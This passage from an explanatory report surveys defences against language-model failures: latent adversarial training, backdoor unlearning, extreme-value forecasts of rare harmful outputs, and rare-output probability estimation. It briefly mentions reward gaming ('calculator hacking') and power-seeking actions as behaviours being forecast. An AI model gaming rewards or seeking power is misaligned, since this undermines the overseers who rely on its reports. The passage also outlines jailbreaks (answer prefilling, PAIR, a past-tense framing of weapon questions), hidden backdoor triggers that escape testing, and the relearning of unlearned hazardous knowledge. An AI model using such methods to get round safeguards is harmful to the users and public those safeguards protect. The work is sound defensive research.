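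Latent training also worked well against jailbreaks, and it used far less compute than R2D2. Combined with attacks on the embeddings, it needed nine times as much compute as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed more than 6,500 times as much. In one of the attacks, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. On Llama-3-8B, this attack's success rate fell from 49% to 14% with refusal training and to 7% with latent training added. Another attack, PAIR, succeeded 9% of the time on the original model, 14% after refusal training and 3% after latent training.

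The harmful knowledge was still in the models, however. In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous facts about biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. This restored 75% of the lost performance on average, or 60% if the forgetting had included latent training.

A more recent approach uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to lose one backdoor also weakened several others, in six language models from three families. A developer could therefore plant a backdoor and later remove it, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. Removing one backdoor weakened another when the two removals shifted the model's activations in similar ways, which is hard to check for a backdoor that nobody has found.

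### Activations that no input produces

The main objection to latent training is that no real input could produce some of the altered activations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as a strength, because it lets the training reach failures that a search over inputs would miss. But it also means that some of the training goes to situations that can't occur, which may reduce the model's accuracy with no benefit.

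The attacker can also miss real failures that require larger changes than it is allowed to make. In the toy network, if the attacker may change the sum by at most 4, the sum reaches no more than 9 and the attacker finds no failure. If it may change the sum by 10, it finds many failures, but only 2% of them correspond to a real input, because the ten inputs can't add up to more than 10. A limit of 5 avoids both problems, but only someone who already understands the network could know that. Casper and colleagues say that in real networks the size of the change is hard to interpret and that they found no principled way to choose it. The results also depend on which layer the attacker changes.

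To avoid unrealistic activations, they keep every changed activation within the range seen in the current batch of training examples. In the toy network, the sums in a batch of a hundred random inputs rarely go above 8, so the same precaution would rule out the real failure along with the impossible sums.

Even within the limit, the attacker's gradient search can miss the worst change, so a low loss under latent attacks does not prove that the model is safe. Later tests have found many failures that latent training left behind. Hu and colleagues' generated prompts still elicited 94% of the behaviours they tried from a model trained this way. Sheshadri and colleagues got past their own model by hand, using a method close to the past-tense trick: they asked about the history of a homemade weapon, then about how to make it.

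### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Sometimes a developer can't remove a failure but needs to know whether it will matter. Jones and colleagues warned that a small beta test can miss failures that appear after billions of requests, and they proposed a way to forecast them. Their method uses the fact that a query can be risky even if the model has never given a bad answer to it.

For each test query, the forecasting method estimates the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It uses the model's word probabilities, so it can estimate p even when p is far too small to observe in a few samples. Most queries have a tiny p, and a few have a larger one. The method then forecasts the largest p that will turn up among many more queries.

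They first convert each probability into a score:

```
score = −log( −log p )
```

The score rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, says that for many distributions the chance of exceeding a high score falls off exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, that is a straight line:

```
log( share of queries with a score above t )  ≈  b − a · t
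```

The developer fits a and b to the highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n queries should then score near (b + log n) / a, the value that one query in n exceeds.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has p above 10^−6 and the single riskiest has p = 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, while the number of queries grew tenfold. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third:

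| Queries | Forecast p for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The test therefore predicts that some user among a million will have about a 7% chance of getting a bad answer, even though the model would almost certainly have given none during the test. But small errors in measurement can change the forecast considerably. If the first measurement had been 10^−7 instead of 10^−6, that chance would be 18%, and if it had been 10^−5.5, it would be 3%.

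Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. The forecasts still held when the number of queries grew by as much as a thousandfold, and most misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but they cannot certify that a model meets a strict limit.

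The method relies on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the real ones. If one query in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has about a one in 1,000 chance of including it. If the test misses the trigger, the other queries' scores may still fit a straight line perfectly and give no hint that the trigger exists. The scores may also give no hint of a new kind of jailbreak that an attacker invents after the test. Even ordinary use can differ enough from the test queries to make a prediction wrong, as OpenAI found with calculator hacking.

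### Probabilities too small to sample

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a more basic version of the problem in their 2024 paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They assumed the input distribution is known exactly and asked how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a sample.

One family of methods is importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues had used to estimate how often a simulated humanoid falls. It draws inputs from a second distribution Q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change. If D is the real distribution, each failure counts as D(x)/Q(x) instead of 1:

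```
failure rate  =  average over x from Q of  [ D(x)/Q(x) if x fails, otherwise 0 ]
```

For the toy network with two inputs, Q could draw both inputs from between 0.9 and 1. Half of the draws then fail and each failure counts as 0.01, which gives the correct rate of 0.005. With ten inputs, the same choice of Q produces a failure only once in 3.6 million draws. A better Q would have to concentrate on the unsafe corner, and choosing such a Q requires knowing roughly where the corner is.

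The other family, activation extrapolation, needs no failing input. It records the network's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. A crude version for the ten-input toy network would fit a bell curve to the sum of the inputs. With an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.91, the curve gives a chance of about 4 in 100 million that the sum exceeds 9.9. The true chance is 3 in 10^17, so the estimate is more than a billion times too high. But it still indicates that the failure could exist, which a random sample with no failures doesn't.

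Wu and Hilton compared both families on small transformers with up to four layers. The rare event was the model predicting one particular token, which had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They ran each model more than 4 billion times to establish the true rates, then gave each method about 65,000 runs to estimate them. Both families did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

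Importance sampling still depends on a search for failing inputs, so it would estimate the rate of failures from a well-hidden backdoor as zero. Wu and Hilton point out that developers could also use a good estimate in training, by directly lowering the estimated probability of failure. Adversarial training is the special case in which the estimate comes from failures already found. Wu and Hilton conclude that stronger guarantees will require new estimation methods. In 2026, Angell and colleagues tested much larger models, but they measured how often given prompts produce harmful answers, not how often unknown prompts do.

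The table compares what each approach requires and what it has achieved so far.

| Approach | What the developer must specify | What is guaranteed | Scale reached in these experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | An exact rule and the set of inputs it covers | No failure in that set, once a verifier has confirmed it | Small image classifiers, and a robot controller with 541 inputs |
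| Latent adversarial training | Examples of good behaviour (and of bad behaviour, if the attack has a target), the layers to change and the size of the change | Nothing | Language models with 8 billion parameters |
| Forecasts from the riskiest queries | A test for the behaviour and a realistic sample of queries | Nothing, but most misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten | Up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test |
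| Low-probability estimation | An exact test for the output and the exact distribution of inputs | Nothing | Transformers with up to four layers |
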